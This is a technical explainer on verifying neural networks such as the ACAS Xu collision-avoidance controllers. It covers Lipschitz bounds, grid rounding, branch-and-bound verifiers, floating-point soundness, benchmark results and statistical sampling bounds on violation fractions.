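Some restricted networks are easier. A randomized algorithm by Froese and colleagues approximates L efficiently for convex networks with one hidden layer and few inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that the running time of such an algorithm can't be a function of the dimension multiplied by a polynomial in the required precision.

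If distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, however, the exact Lipschitz constant of a convex network takes polynomial time to compute. The slope of a convex function never decreases along any direction, so we only need the limiting slope in both directions along each input. Networks trained in the ordinary way are rarely convex, so this doesn't help with ACAS Xu.

### Tighter bounds from local information

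In practice, the upper bound must be tight enough to use. LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, this turns the search for a bound into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization over matrices. These matrices grow with the number of layers, whereas ECLipsE, a successor, works through the network one layer at a time. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use doesn't grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

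These bounds apply to all possible inputs, including those far outside the domain, where the network may be much steeper. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) instead bounds L within a given ball of inputs. At each layer, the algorithm bounds how much each neuron's weighted sum can vary over the ball. If a neuron stays on or stays off throughout the ball, its slope is known exactly, which tightens the bounds for later layers.

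Local bounds can be far tighter than the bound from multiplying the layers' factors. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a 30-layer network with five inputs, for which the multiplied bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰ and the actual slope at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As they shrank the ball's radius from 5 to 1/3,125, their local bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and came close to that slope. On a digit classifier trained to be robust, local bounds certified regions with an average radius 6.14 times as large as those from the multiplied bound.

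Covering a large domain requires many balls. The most accurate version of the algorithm produced its sharp drop at a radius of 1/25. A regular grid needs 28⁵, or about 17 million, balls of that radius to cover a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and L must be computed separately for each ball. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods for large regions, because the local bound is then close to the global one.

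### Rounding inputs to the grid

If a system rounds each input x to a grid point q(x) before running the network f, it computes f(q(x)). The network only runs at grid points, so checking all of them is exhaustive. The check needs no Lipschitz constant and works for networks of any size or type, as long as they run quickly enough to evaluate every grid point.

Rounding inputs to a grid with a step of 0.25 removes all the toy network's violations. The worst input, (0.35, 0.6), rounds to (0.25, 0.5), where the output is −0.1 instead of 0.1. All 25 grid points pass, so the rounded system satisfies the property over the whole square. The original network still violates it on 2% of the square. The proof applies only to the rounded system, so it is useful only if the deployed system rounds its inputs.

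This design suits collision avoidance because the lookup table that the networks replace has scores only at grid points. Jia and Rinard placed their rounding layer in front of trained networks and chose a grid that includes every point in the table. The extra layer added about 2% to the computing time.

They tested property 9 of Katz and colleagues, which concerns a nearby intruder when the previous advisory was weak right. The network must switch to strong left. They compared the time with that of ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal computation:

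| | Five hidden layers of 50 neurons | Seven hidden layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, several processor cores | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Grid points for property 9, one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 grid points, one core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The last row is the most useful, because a single pass over the full grid can check any number of properties. Using the larger network barely changes how long the grid check takes but makes ReluVal about 275 times slower.

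The check for property 9 used only the 60 grid points within the property's limits, which is probably too few. Angles on the grid are about 0.157 radians apart. The property allows angles down to −0.4, and any angle between −0.4 and about −0.393 rounds to −0.471. That grid point lies outside the limits, but the network receives it for some inputs inside them. Jia and Rinard's definition of the check includes such points, and the full grid contains them, so the omission is easy to repair.

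How rounding affects accuracy is less clear. The smaller network chose the same advisory as the table at 96.87% of the grid points and the larger one at 98.54%. But rounding leaves grid points unchanged, so these figures don't measure any loss of accuracy at inputs between grid points. Rounding can shift an angle at those inputs by up to 4.5 degrees, and the advisory can jump when an input crosses the midpoint between two grid values. Jia and Rinard didn't simulate their rounded networks and instead rely on earlier simulations in which reading the nearest table entry gave effective advice.

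The experiment also doesn't settle properties P1 to P4, which all require the ownship to fly at 980 feet per second or more. Jia and Rinard couldn't get the original training table, so they used a modified public version with speeds of only 50 to 200 feet per second.

Adding another input with 41 values would make the full check take 41 times as long. Unlike in the Lipschitz argument, a small safety margin doesn't require a finer grid. The designer chooses the grid based on how much rounding the application tolerates.

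### Rounding in a complete flight

One correct advisory doesn't prevent a collision by itself, because the aircraft move and the system issues new advice every second. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran extended rounding to whole encounters. They rounded the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds, then converted the rounded values into inputs for the original 45 networks.

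Their method works backwards from a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation:

1. Divide all such states into small sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep the states in which the system would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
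4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves that set safe, or until the aircraft are far enough apart for an encounter to begin, which reveals a possible collision course.

The full problem had 1,267,200 starting sets, with positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The search usually found a collision within a minute, and replaying it without rounding also produced one. In one case, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

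Bak and Tran then limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. This time they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a large server. The result assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight.

Bak and Tran point out that, even under those assumptions, the result doesn't show that the original system is safe at these speeds. Collisions found by the method are easier to transfer to the original system, because one can replay them without rounding. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found a collision in the original system, with the ownship flying at 964.1 feet per second.

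Random simulation would probably have missed that collision. When the aircraft were also losing vertical separation, simulations averaged only 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. Across 150 million such encounters, none of the collisions involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second.

### Tiles of world states

A grid over the inputs is hopeless for a camera image with 1,024 pixels. But the images a network will meet in a simple scene may depend on only a few quantities, such as where the camera is. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, divide the possible states of the world into tiles instead, and use them to check whether the network's answers are correct. Their algorithm, Tiler, has five steps:

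1. Divide the space of world states into tiles that together cover all of it.
2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest correct answers, l and u.
3. Calculate a box of inputs that contains every image the camera could record from a state in the tile.
4. Use a verifier to find bounds l′ and u′ on the network's output over that box.
5. Compare the two ranges. The network's error in this tile is at most max(u′ − l, u − l′).

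Suppose a tile covers camera positions from 10.0 to 10.1, and the network's output over the corresponding box lies between 9.8 and 10.4. The error is then at most 0.4, which would occur if the camera were at 10.0 and the network output 10.4. Because each check covers a complete tile and the tiles leave no gaps, the largest error bound over all tiles holds for the whole domain.

In the first case study, the network estimates a camera's sideways offset from the centre of a road and its viewing angle. The angle ranges from −60 to 60 degrees and the offset from −40 to 40 units, with each lane 50 units wide. Yang and Rinard used tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, which makes 960,000 tiles. For each tile, they solved four optimization problems to find the lowest and highest values of both outputs. Solving all of them took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

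| | Offset (units) | Angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Proven limit on the error | 12.66 | 7.13 |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08 |

The true maximum error must lie between the two rows. An offset error of 12.66 units is about a quarter of a lane, which may be too much for steering a car. On 99% of the domain, the offset error is proven to be below 2.65 units. Sampling also showed that the large bounds mostly occur where the network's actual errors are large.

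Part of the remaining gap comes from the tiles. Even a perfect network would get an error bound equal to the width of the tile, because Tiler compares the two ranges without matching each image to its own correct answer. The boxes also contain images that no camera position could produce. Smaller tiles reduce both effects. The largest tiles were also not the fastest to check, because more neurons can switch on or off within them, which makes each optimization problem harder. Starting with larger tiles and splitting only those that failed took 9 hours instead of 45 and gave nearly the same coverage as using the smallest tiles throughout.

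In the second case study, a network identifies a sign as a square, a triangle or a circle from 1,024 laser distance measurements. The sensor's distance and angle vary, and each shape has its own set of tiles covering these two quantities. Yang and Rinard proved the classification correct on 96.9% of the domain with 5,400 tiles per shape, and on 98.6% with 21,600. They verified every tile for the triangle. Some of the other tiles failed because of real weaknesses in the network, and others only because the box included impossible measurements.

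This second guarantee is probabilistic even where the check succeeds. The measurement noise follows a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no finite box can contain every possible measurement. Yang and Rinard widened each box by five standard deviations on both sides. For any state in a verified tile, all 1,024 measurements then fall inside the box with probability above 99.9%.

Both results depend on an accurate model of how the world produces inputs. The road scene has a fixed camera height, fixed lighting and no other cars. To detect departures from the model, Tiler can check whether a new image lies in any of the stored boxes. In a test with 500 images of each kind, it accepted every image from the modelled scene and rejected every image with added noise or a different road. The guarantee doesn't cover an image outside every box, but the system can raise an alert.

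The number of tiles grows with the number of quantities that describe the world, while the number of pixels mainly affects the time per tile. Adding a third quantity, divided into 1,000 intervals, would lengthen the 15-hour road check to about 20 months, even if each tile took no longer to check. The ACAS Xu inputs are already physical quantities such as distance and speed, so there is no camera to model, and each tile is a box in the input domain.

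## Splitting the domain so that every part is covered

Random input segmentation divides each input's range into segments but checks only one random value from each segment of a fixed input. Input splitting keeps the whole segment instead. Each combination of segments, one per input, is a box, and the boxes together cover the domain. If the property holds on every box, it holds everywhere, so the answer can be UNSAT. With four segments per input, an ACAS Xu network has 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes, fewer than the 1,280 slices that random input segmentation would check.

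A box is harder to check than a slice because all the inputs vary at once. Most verifiers therefore start by calculating bounds on the output that may be wider than its true range, and split the box if the bounds aren't tight enough.

### Bound, test and split

The basic procedure keeps a list of boxes that still need checking:

1. Put the whole domain on the list.
2. Take a box from the list and calculate bounds on the network's output over that box.
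3. If the bounds satisfy the property, discard the box, since it can't contain a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, run the network on one or more points in the box. If one of them violates the property, stop and return SAT.
5. If none does, cut the box in two, add both halves to the list and go back to step 2.
6. When the list is empty, return UNSAT.

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest bounds, by carrying a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. Take the toy network's box with x₁ from 0.5 to 0.75 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.5. The neuron max(0, x₁ − 0.35) is at least 0.15 there, and max(0, 0.6 − x₂) is at least 0.1. The output is therefore at most 0.1 − 0.15 − 0.1 = −0.15, which proves that y is at most 0 at every point in the box. The upper bounds for all 16 boxes are:

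| | x₁ from 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ from 0.75 to 1 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.4 |
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.4 | −0.65 |

These bounds prove the property on 15 of the 16 boxes, while the Lipschitz argument proved it on only 11. The remaining box has an upper bound of 0.1, so it may contain a violation. Its centre, (0.375, 0.625), gives y = 0.05, which violates the property, so the answer is SAT.

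The procedure doesn't need to create all 16 boxes. If it starts with the whole square and halves x₁ and x₂ in turn, the right half needs no further splitting after the first cut, because y is at most −0.05 there. It reaches the same counterexample after bounding at most nine boxes.

As boxes shrink, interval bounds approach the true range of outputs, so the procedure eventually proves any property that holds with some margin. If the property fails on a region with some volume, the tests in step 4 eventually find a point in it. The procedure may run forever if the worst output lies exactly at the limit.

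### Rounding error when the margin is zero

Two of the boxes in the table have a bound of exactly 0, which is just enough to pass, but rounding can make them fail on a computer. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.35 − 0.25 and 0.6 − 0.5 both come out slightly below 0.1, so both bounds become about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and neither box passes. Splitting doesn't help, because one of the smaller boxes always touches the tip of the diamond. A program that runs the toy network would also return this tiny positive output at (0.25, 0.6), so whether the property holds there depends on whether we mean the formula or the program.

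This error only causes a false alarm. An error in the other direction could make a verifier accept a box that contains a violation. A tool can prevent this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT is sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. However, many tools get their speed from graphics processors, and α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit precision.

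Even a proof with careful rounding applies to an ideal network that calculates with real numbers. The deployed program rounds at every step, and its result can depend on the order of the additions. The 2026 competition used one fixed version of the software to check counterexamples, which makes borderline cases reproducible. Ladner and colleagues point out that the definition of a valid counterexample still depends on the implementation. Requiring a margin well above the possible rounding error avoids most of these problems.

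Engineers may also round a network's weights to save memory, and a proof for the original weights doesn't cover the rounded ones. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the weights of a layer vary within a small range. When that range corresponded to 8-bit rounding of one layer, the tool certified 69 of 100 handwritten digits, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It doesn't yet model the rounding that occurs during fixed-point arithmetic.

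### Which input to split

The length of a proof can depend heavily on which input is cut. For example, interval arithmetic can't prove the earlier property, that the toy network's output is at least −1.5, over the whole square because it gives a lower bound of −1.9. Halving x₁ gives lower bounds of −1.4 and −1.55, so one half needs a second cut. Halving x₂ gives −1.5 and −1.4, which completes the proof with two boxes, although the first bound leaves no margin.

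A common rule is to cut the longest side, but that doesn't help here because both sides have length 1. The rule also ignores how strongly each input affects the output. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) instead estimate how much each input's width adds to the size of the output bounds, and cut the input that adds the most. Compared with a rule based on the network's slope at the centre of the box, this reduced the average number of subproblems on the ACAS Xu problems from about 8,580 to 620, and the longest run from 85 seconds to 15.

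The difference arises because a slope measures how strongly an input affects the network's output at one point, while splitting is meant to reduce the error in the verifier's bounds. An input may have a strong effect that the bounds already capture well, and splitting its range then tightens them very little.

### Linear bounds

On the toy network, interval arithmetic gives bounds that are too loose because it allows both neurons of a pair to reach their maximum at once. Linear bounds avoid much of this error by expressing each neuron's limits as functions of the inputs.

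If a neuron's weighted sum h can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive, then

αh ≤ max(0, h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range.

For x₁ between 0 and 1, the upper bounds on the two neurons for x₁ are 0.65x₁ and 0.35(1 − x₁). Their sum is 0.35 + 0.3x₁, which is at most 0.65. Interval arithmetic gave 1. For x₂, the corresponding sum is 0.6 − 0.2x₂. Subtracting both sums from 0.1 gives

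y ≥ −0.85 − 0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂.

The right-hand side is lowest at the corner (1, 0), where it equals −1.15. This is the true minimum, so linear bounds prove that y is at least −1.5 without any splitting.

Bounds on deeper networks are rarely exact, because each layer's error carries over into the next. The choice of α then matters, so α,β-CROWN adjusts it for each neuron by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

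Linear bounds can also remove part of a box without splitting it. Setting α = 1 for max(0, x₁ − 0.35) and α = 0 for the other three neurons gives y ≤ 0.45 − x₁, so the earlier property that y is at most 0 can be violated only where x₁ is below 0.45. Three other choices of α show that a violation also requires x₁ to be above 0.25 and x₂ to be between 0.5 and 0.7. These four bounds shrink the search to a box that covers 4% of the square, and the centre of that box is a counterexample.

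Koller and colleagues use this principle to remove inputs that the bounds already prove safe. They represent a set of inputs as a centre plus a combination of directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. As the set passes through the network, the directions change but the factors do not, so a condition for an unsafe output can be written as a condition on the input factors. The algorithm uses that condition to shrink the input box before computing the bounds again.

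On ACAS Xu, this refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 and the longest run from 32.5 seconds to 15.1. The average run time rose slightly, from 0.7 seconds to 0.8, because each step takes more work and plain splitting was already fast on these problems. Domain clipping, a separate method from 2025, also uses linear constraints to discard parts of a box that need no further checking.

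### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

A verifier can also split on whether a neuron is on or off, as Reluplex does. In the toy network, splitting at x₁ = 0.35 fixes the state of both neurons for x₁, and splitting at x₂ = 0.6 fixes the state of the other two. The network is linear on each of the four resulting pieces, so the bounds are exact. Repeatedly halving boxes would take many cuts to get close to these lines.

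Neuron splitting is especially useful for images. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, far too many to check, while only some of the neurons may need a split. Neuron splitting also guarantees that the procedure ends, because the network is linear once every neuron is fixed to one of its linear pieces, although the number of cases can be exponential in the number of neurons.

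With few inputs, cutting the input range is often better, since one cut can settle several neurons at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, compared the two on small control networks. Their tool describes a set of safe inputs as a collection of flat-sided regions and adds regions until it reaches a target coverage, here 75% of all safe inputs:

| Task | Regions with input splitting | Time | Regions with neuron splitting | Time |
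|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 3 | 4.2 s | 106 | 12.6 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 36 | 35.1 s | 134 | 14.2 s |
| Rejoining a formation | 2 | 3.6 s | 226 | 34.9 s |

Input splitting always needed fewer regions, but it was slower on the landing task because the tool tries a cut along every input before choosing one.

### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

ReluVal, the 2018 verifier that Jia and Rinard used for comparison, already combined output bounds with repeated halving of the inputs. That same year, Rudy Bunel and colleagues described several verifiers as forms of branch and bound, a general method that splits a problem into parts and discards those it can settle using bounds. Most leading tools still use this method, with tighter bounds and graphics processors that handle many boxes at once.

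These tools solve almost all of the standard ACAS Xu problems. Koller and colleagues compare their own tool, CORA, with the five leading entrants in the 2024 verification competition on its 186 ACAS Xu problems:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 46 | 1 |
| CORA | 138 | 47 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 138 | 46 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 137 | 47 | 2 |
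| Marabou | 134 | 45 | 7 |

CORA ran on a laptop with a graphics processor, while the others ran on the competition's servers. It solved 99.5% of the problems with the graphics processor and 95.7% without it.

P1 gives the clearest comparison with the earlier methods. CORA proved it on all 45 networks, using an average of 278 subproblems and 1.0 second per network. The slowest took 1.9 seconds. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours on the networks where it succeeded, and FANNet+ timed out on all 45 after two hours. Newer hardware explains part of the difference, but the 278 subproblems are also fewer than the 352 slices that FANNet+ tried to check.

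The competition has grown since then. Kaulen and colleagues report eight teams in 2025, and eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, and second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

SuperSimple, one of the 2026 entrants, does no splitting. It uses an optimizer to search for a counterexample, then calculates linear bounds once for the whole input set and returns "unknown" if they are inconclusive. It still finished ninth, ahead of four tools. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, suggests using it to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

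NNV, which finished fifth, first runs simulations and then applies increasingly precise methods, from fast approximate bounds to exact analysis. It uses exact analysis only if necessary and feasible, and can then construct the complete set of counterexamples. NNV3 adds a sampling-based mode for networks too large for these methods, but that mode gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The 2026 competition added a benchmark of monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks. These properties are harder to verify because they compare the outputs for two different inputs, so a verifier may have to split a domain with up to ten dimensions instead of five.

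### SobolBox: bounds from sample points

SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, also calculates output bounds, but from sample points. It starts with a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads evenly over the domain. In the unit square, the first 16 points include one in each of 16 equal boxes, as a 4 by 4 grid would. But the Sobol points have 16 different values of x₁ instead of the grid's four, so three of them fall inside the vertical strip that the 25-point grid missed.

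None of these 16 points falls in the toy network's diamond. The closest is (0.4375, 0.5625), where y = −0.025. SobolBox handles such cases by running optimizers from the most promising points. An optimizer starting from the closest point would enter the diamond after moving each input by slightly more than 0.0125.

When its search finds no violation, SobolBox takes the lowest and highest outputs it has found as bounds and returns UNSAT if they exclude a violation. The network's true range may be wider, so this result can be wrong. If SobolBox used only the 16 points, without the optimizers, it would take −0.025 as the maximum and wrongly conclude that y is never above 0. Interval and linear bounds can err only by being too wide. Ladner and colleagues include the developer's description of these UNSAT results as "high-confidence but unsound". Naseer and colleagues are more careful and report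 NF instead of UNSAT in such cases.

### What happens when a verifier skips boxes

A bug can make a sound method skip part of the domain. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known counterexamples to detect such errors. They chose inputs near the edge of the permitted range and trained each network to misclassify them by a small margin. At the same time, they trained it to resist attacks on nearby inputs, using the 300 most recent attacks on each example. They kept only counterexamples that several strong attacks failed to find, including one attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

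The hidden regions can be thin. On one network with 25 inputs, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026, in a domain of width 1. A cube that extends this far in each direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the domain, although the actual regions may extend further in some directions.

The benchmark revealed real bugs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly verified networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values, because a library they shared was written as if these neighbourhoods never overlap. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 90% to 100% of the cases on the two transformer networks. No tool returned a false result on the ordinary fully connected ReLU networks, the type used in ACAS Xu.

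Zhou and colleagues also deliberately introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, making them discard a random share of the new boxes after each round of splitting. They then ran the modified tools on four networks with hidden counterexamples. Neither tool falsely reported "verified" until the discarded share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the network. By 46%, both tools did so for every hidden counterexample.

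A verifier still can't safely skip a third of the domain. If it discards 30% of the boxes in every round, the box with the counterexample has a 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% chance of surviving ten rounds. By then the tool has almost certainly lost the counterexample, but it can't return "verified" while other boxes remain on its list, so with a limit of 100 seconds it probably timed out.

A calculation supports this explanation. If each unsettled box produces two new ones and the tool discards a share b of the new boxes, the list grows by a factor of 2(1 − b) per round, so it stops growing at b = 50%. The tool also removes boxes it has proved safe, which lowers the threshold slightly, to close to the observed 38% to 46%. The experiment therefore measures when the list empties more than when the verifier misses a violation.

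A second artificial bug supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues shrank the input ranges and the limits on the neurons before each proof. The hidden counterexamples lie in the outermost 2% of the range, so shrinking it by more than 2% excludes them. But on a network with 25 inputs, the first false "verified" appeared only at a 26% reduction, when the tool was checking just 0.74²⁵ ≈ 0.05% of the original volume. Not returning "verified" on a difficult problem is therefore weak evidence that a verifier covers the whole domain.

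### Guaranteeing part of the domain

Branch and bound can prove that a specific part of the domain is safe even when a full proof is impractical, or impossible because the property fails somewhere. In the toy example, the 15 boxes that passed cover 93.75% of the square, and no input in them violates the property.

PREMAP extends this idea to parts of boxes. It approximates the preimage, which is the set of all inputs that produce an acceptable output. For the toy network, one choice of α in the linear bounds gives

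y ≤ x₂ − x₁ − 0.15.

The output is therefore at most 0 wherever x₂ is at most x₁ + 0.15, which guarantees 64% of the square without any splitting. Applying a similar bound to the one box that failed adds a triangle of area 0.02, which raises the guaranteed share from 93.75% to 95.75%. Splitting on the neurons would give exactly 98%, the true safe share.

The algorithm starts with one region for the whole domain. It uses random samples to estimate where its approximation misses the most safe inputs, splits that part, and calculates new bounds. It also adjusts α to make the guaranteed region as large as possible, whereas a standard verifier tries to improve the bound at the worst point. The user can stop it at any time and keep the regions found so far.

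Sampling only guides the search, so every point in the final regions is safe even if the estimates are poor. Guaranteeing that a given percentage of the domain is safe requires calculating the regions' volumes exactly, which takes a lot of computation when the domain has many dimensions. The regions don't overlap, so their volumes can be added.

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on VCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that gives vertical advisories. In their scenario, the intruder is below the ownship and descending while the ownship is climbing, so the correct advisory is clear of conflict. PREMAP proved in 5.6 seconds, using six regions, that the network gives this advisory on 90.8% of the domain. The search stopped because it had reached its 90% target, and the remaining 9.2% may contain both safe and unsafe inputs. The network has one hidden layer of 21 neurons, and only three of its inputs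 varied.

Reaching 90% coverage took 429 seconds and 120 regions for a larger network that controls a simulated moon landing. The number of regions also depends on the size of the domain. On the formation task, tripling the range of one input raised the number of regions needed for the same coverage from 211 to 677. The number can also rise sharply as the coverage target approaches 100%, because the remaining safe inputs lie close to violations.

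*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses another shape, covering the safe inputs with balls. It chooses a centre and calculates the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, which gives the largest safe ball around that centre. It then uses the counterexamples to choose the next centres.

Such results give more information than a plain SAT or a timeout. In one pole-balancing problem, α,β-CROWN correctly reported that the property fails, while PREMAP found two safe regions that cover about 95% of the safe inputs, which could help an engineer decide where to trust the controller. In an image problem that α,β-CROWN left unresolved after 267 seconds, PREMAP took three seconds to find two regions that appeared to cover the entire domain. But Zhang and colleagues estimated this coverage by sampling, so a small violating region could lie outside the two regions.

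## What random samples can say about the unchecked remainder

Even the best verifiers leave some boxes undecided, and FANNet+'s grid points and single-input slices cover none of a domain's volume. Random testing can put an upper bound on how much of the unchecked part violates a property, but it can't prove that the property holds there.

### How many points are enough

Suppose a property fails on a fraction v of the domain. A point drawn uniformly at random satisfies the property with probability 1 − v, and n independent points all satisfy it with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. If v is 1 − R or more, that probability is at most Rⁿ. For a confidence level a, we need enough points to bring Rⁿ down to 1 − a, which means

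n ≥ ln(1 − a) / ln(R).

If all n points pass, the violation fraction is below 1 − R with confidence a. For 99% confidence that the fraction is below 0.01%, a is 0.99 and R is 0.9999, so n is 46,050. At a million evaluations per second, this takes about 0.05 seconds. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many points, but raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more.

The 99% means that if the violation fraction were 0.01% or more, at least 99 out of 100 such tests would find a violation. As with the randomly shifted grid, it is not the probability that the violation fraction is below 0.01%.

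In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) had the more ambitious aim of calculating how many test points guarantee that a program is correct with a given probability. Random points alone can't support that conclusion in a continuous domain, because a violating region can always be too small for them to hit.

If some sampled points fail, the share that fail is an estimate of the violation fraction. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an estimate from n points is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever the true fraction. Keeping the error below 0.01 percentage points with 99% confidence would take about 265 million points by this bound. The number is so large because the bound also covers fractions near 50%, where random variation is greatest.

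Testing all 45 ACAS Xu networks with 46,050 points each would give 45 separate bounds. If every network's violation fraction were just above 0.01%, there would be a 36% chance that at least one would pass. To keep the overall chance of such an error below 1%, each network needs about 84,000 points.

The points also have to be new to the network. If engineers retrain a network after a violation and run the same points again, finding no violations no longer supports the bound. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) makes a similar point about tests designed to find particular faults. Once programmers have corrected those faults, there is no reason to give further weight to the tests that exposed them.

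### What a small fraction can still contain

A region that fills only 0.01% of a five-input domain can still be large, because a box of that volume can span 16% of every input's range. In the domain of P2, that is 57 degrees of each angle, 760 feet of distance and about 9 feet per second of each aircraft's speed. A hostile pilot who knew about such a region could fly into it deliberately, and the bound does not protect against that.

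The bound also depends on how inputs are distributed in use. If the toy network's two inputs always stayed within 0.05 of 0.35 and 0.6 respectively, nearly every input pair would violate the property, although the violation fraction is only 2%. If no part of the domain is more than ten times as likely in use as under uniform sampling, the probability of a violation in use is at most ten times the violation fraction.

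Hamlet and Taylor argue that confidence in everyday performance requires tests that mimic everyday use. If the points are drawn from the distribution of inputs in use, the same formula bounds the probability of a violation in use. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews the objections to this approach. The distribution is often unknown for new software, differs between users and can change over time. Tests drawn from it also rarely reach unusual situations, when a collision-avoidance system may be needed most.

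### One random point per cell

Random input segmentation draws values from segments of the input range instead of the full range. Software engineers have studied the same idea since the 1980s as partition testing, in which they divide a program's inputs into classes and test some inputs from each.

With one random point in each of 16 equal cells, the chance of finding the toy network's diamond was 32%, compared with 28% for 16 independent points.

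Weyuker and Jeng proved in 1991 that, when the cells have equal volume, testing the same number of random points in every cell is at least as likely to find a violation as testing the same total number drawn at random from all the cells together. If cell i has violation fraction vᵢ, testing one point per cell gives a clean run with probability ∏(1 − vᵢ). These factors average 1 − v, and a product of nonnegative numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. The probability of a clean run is therefore highest when the violations are evenly spread, and even then it is only (1 − v)ⁿ, the same as for n independent points.

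The sample-size formula still holds with one random point per cell. Dividing each of five inputs into four segments gives 1,024 cells, and if all 1,024 points pass, the violation fraction is below 0.45% with 99% confidence.

The segments can't improve this bound, because the violations might be evenly spread. They help most if the violating region fills exactly one of the 16 cells, in which case the probability of finding it rises from 64% to 100%. For a region that covers 0.01% of the domain, the probability is about 0.16% with or without segments.

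Cells of unequal size can make the search worse. Suppose we cut the toy network's square at x₁ = 0.1 and test eight points on each side. Half the points fall in a narrow strip without violations, and the chance of finding the diamond drops to 16%. Chen and Yu showed that the number of points should be proportional to cell size. With two points in the strip and 18 in the rest, the chance is 33.3%, compared with 33.2% for 20 independent points. Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, consider this result more applicable than the one for equal cells, because classes of program inputs usually differ in size.

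Hamlet and Taylor distinguish tests that look for failures from tests that build confidence. Partition testing works well for finding failures if some class concentrates on a suspected fault. They find that it has little value for building confidence because it barely differs from random testing. One point per class would be enough if every class contained only correct or only incorrect behaviour, but showing this requires a proof. For neural networks, a verifier can provide that proof by bounding the network's outputs over a box, and the box then needs no test point.

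### What a clean set of slices supports

The same argument extends to slices, which are lines parallel to one input axis. If w is the share of slices that contain a violation, then w is at least v, because a slice can't contribute more than its full length to the violating volume. A random slice is therefore at least as likely to hit a violation as a random point, and n clean slices bound v at least as tightly as n clean points.

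With 99% confidence, the violation fraction would be below 1.3% for the 352 slices that FANNet+ checks on P3 and below 2.0% for the 224 calls on P4. Naseer and colleagues report no such bounds for their 33 NF results. To justify these bounds, one would have to show that the random values are independent and uniform within each segment, and that the solver's proofs on all the slices are correct. A timeout on any slice would invalidate the calculation.

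Slices could support a stronger bound if the violating regions were known to be narrow. If violations never occupied more than 5% of any line, v would be at most 0.05w, and the 1.3% bound would fall to 0.065%. But a run that finds no violations provides no evidence of how wide an undiscovered region is, so the 5% limit would need a separate proof. Without that proof, the bound from slices stays at 1.3%, which 352 random points also give in well under a millisecond.

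Naseer lists the lack of confidence intervals for incomplete analyses as an open problem. The argument above would provide them for random input segmentation, but it also shows that 352 slices are too few to establish much.

### Why exact counting is hard

An exact violation fraction would avoid these statistical qualifications. Verifiers can calculate it by splitting the domain into boxes until the property either holds or fails throughout each one, then adding the volumes of the failing boxes. Unlike a search for a counterexample, which can stop at the first one, this calculation has to resolve every box.

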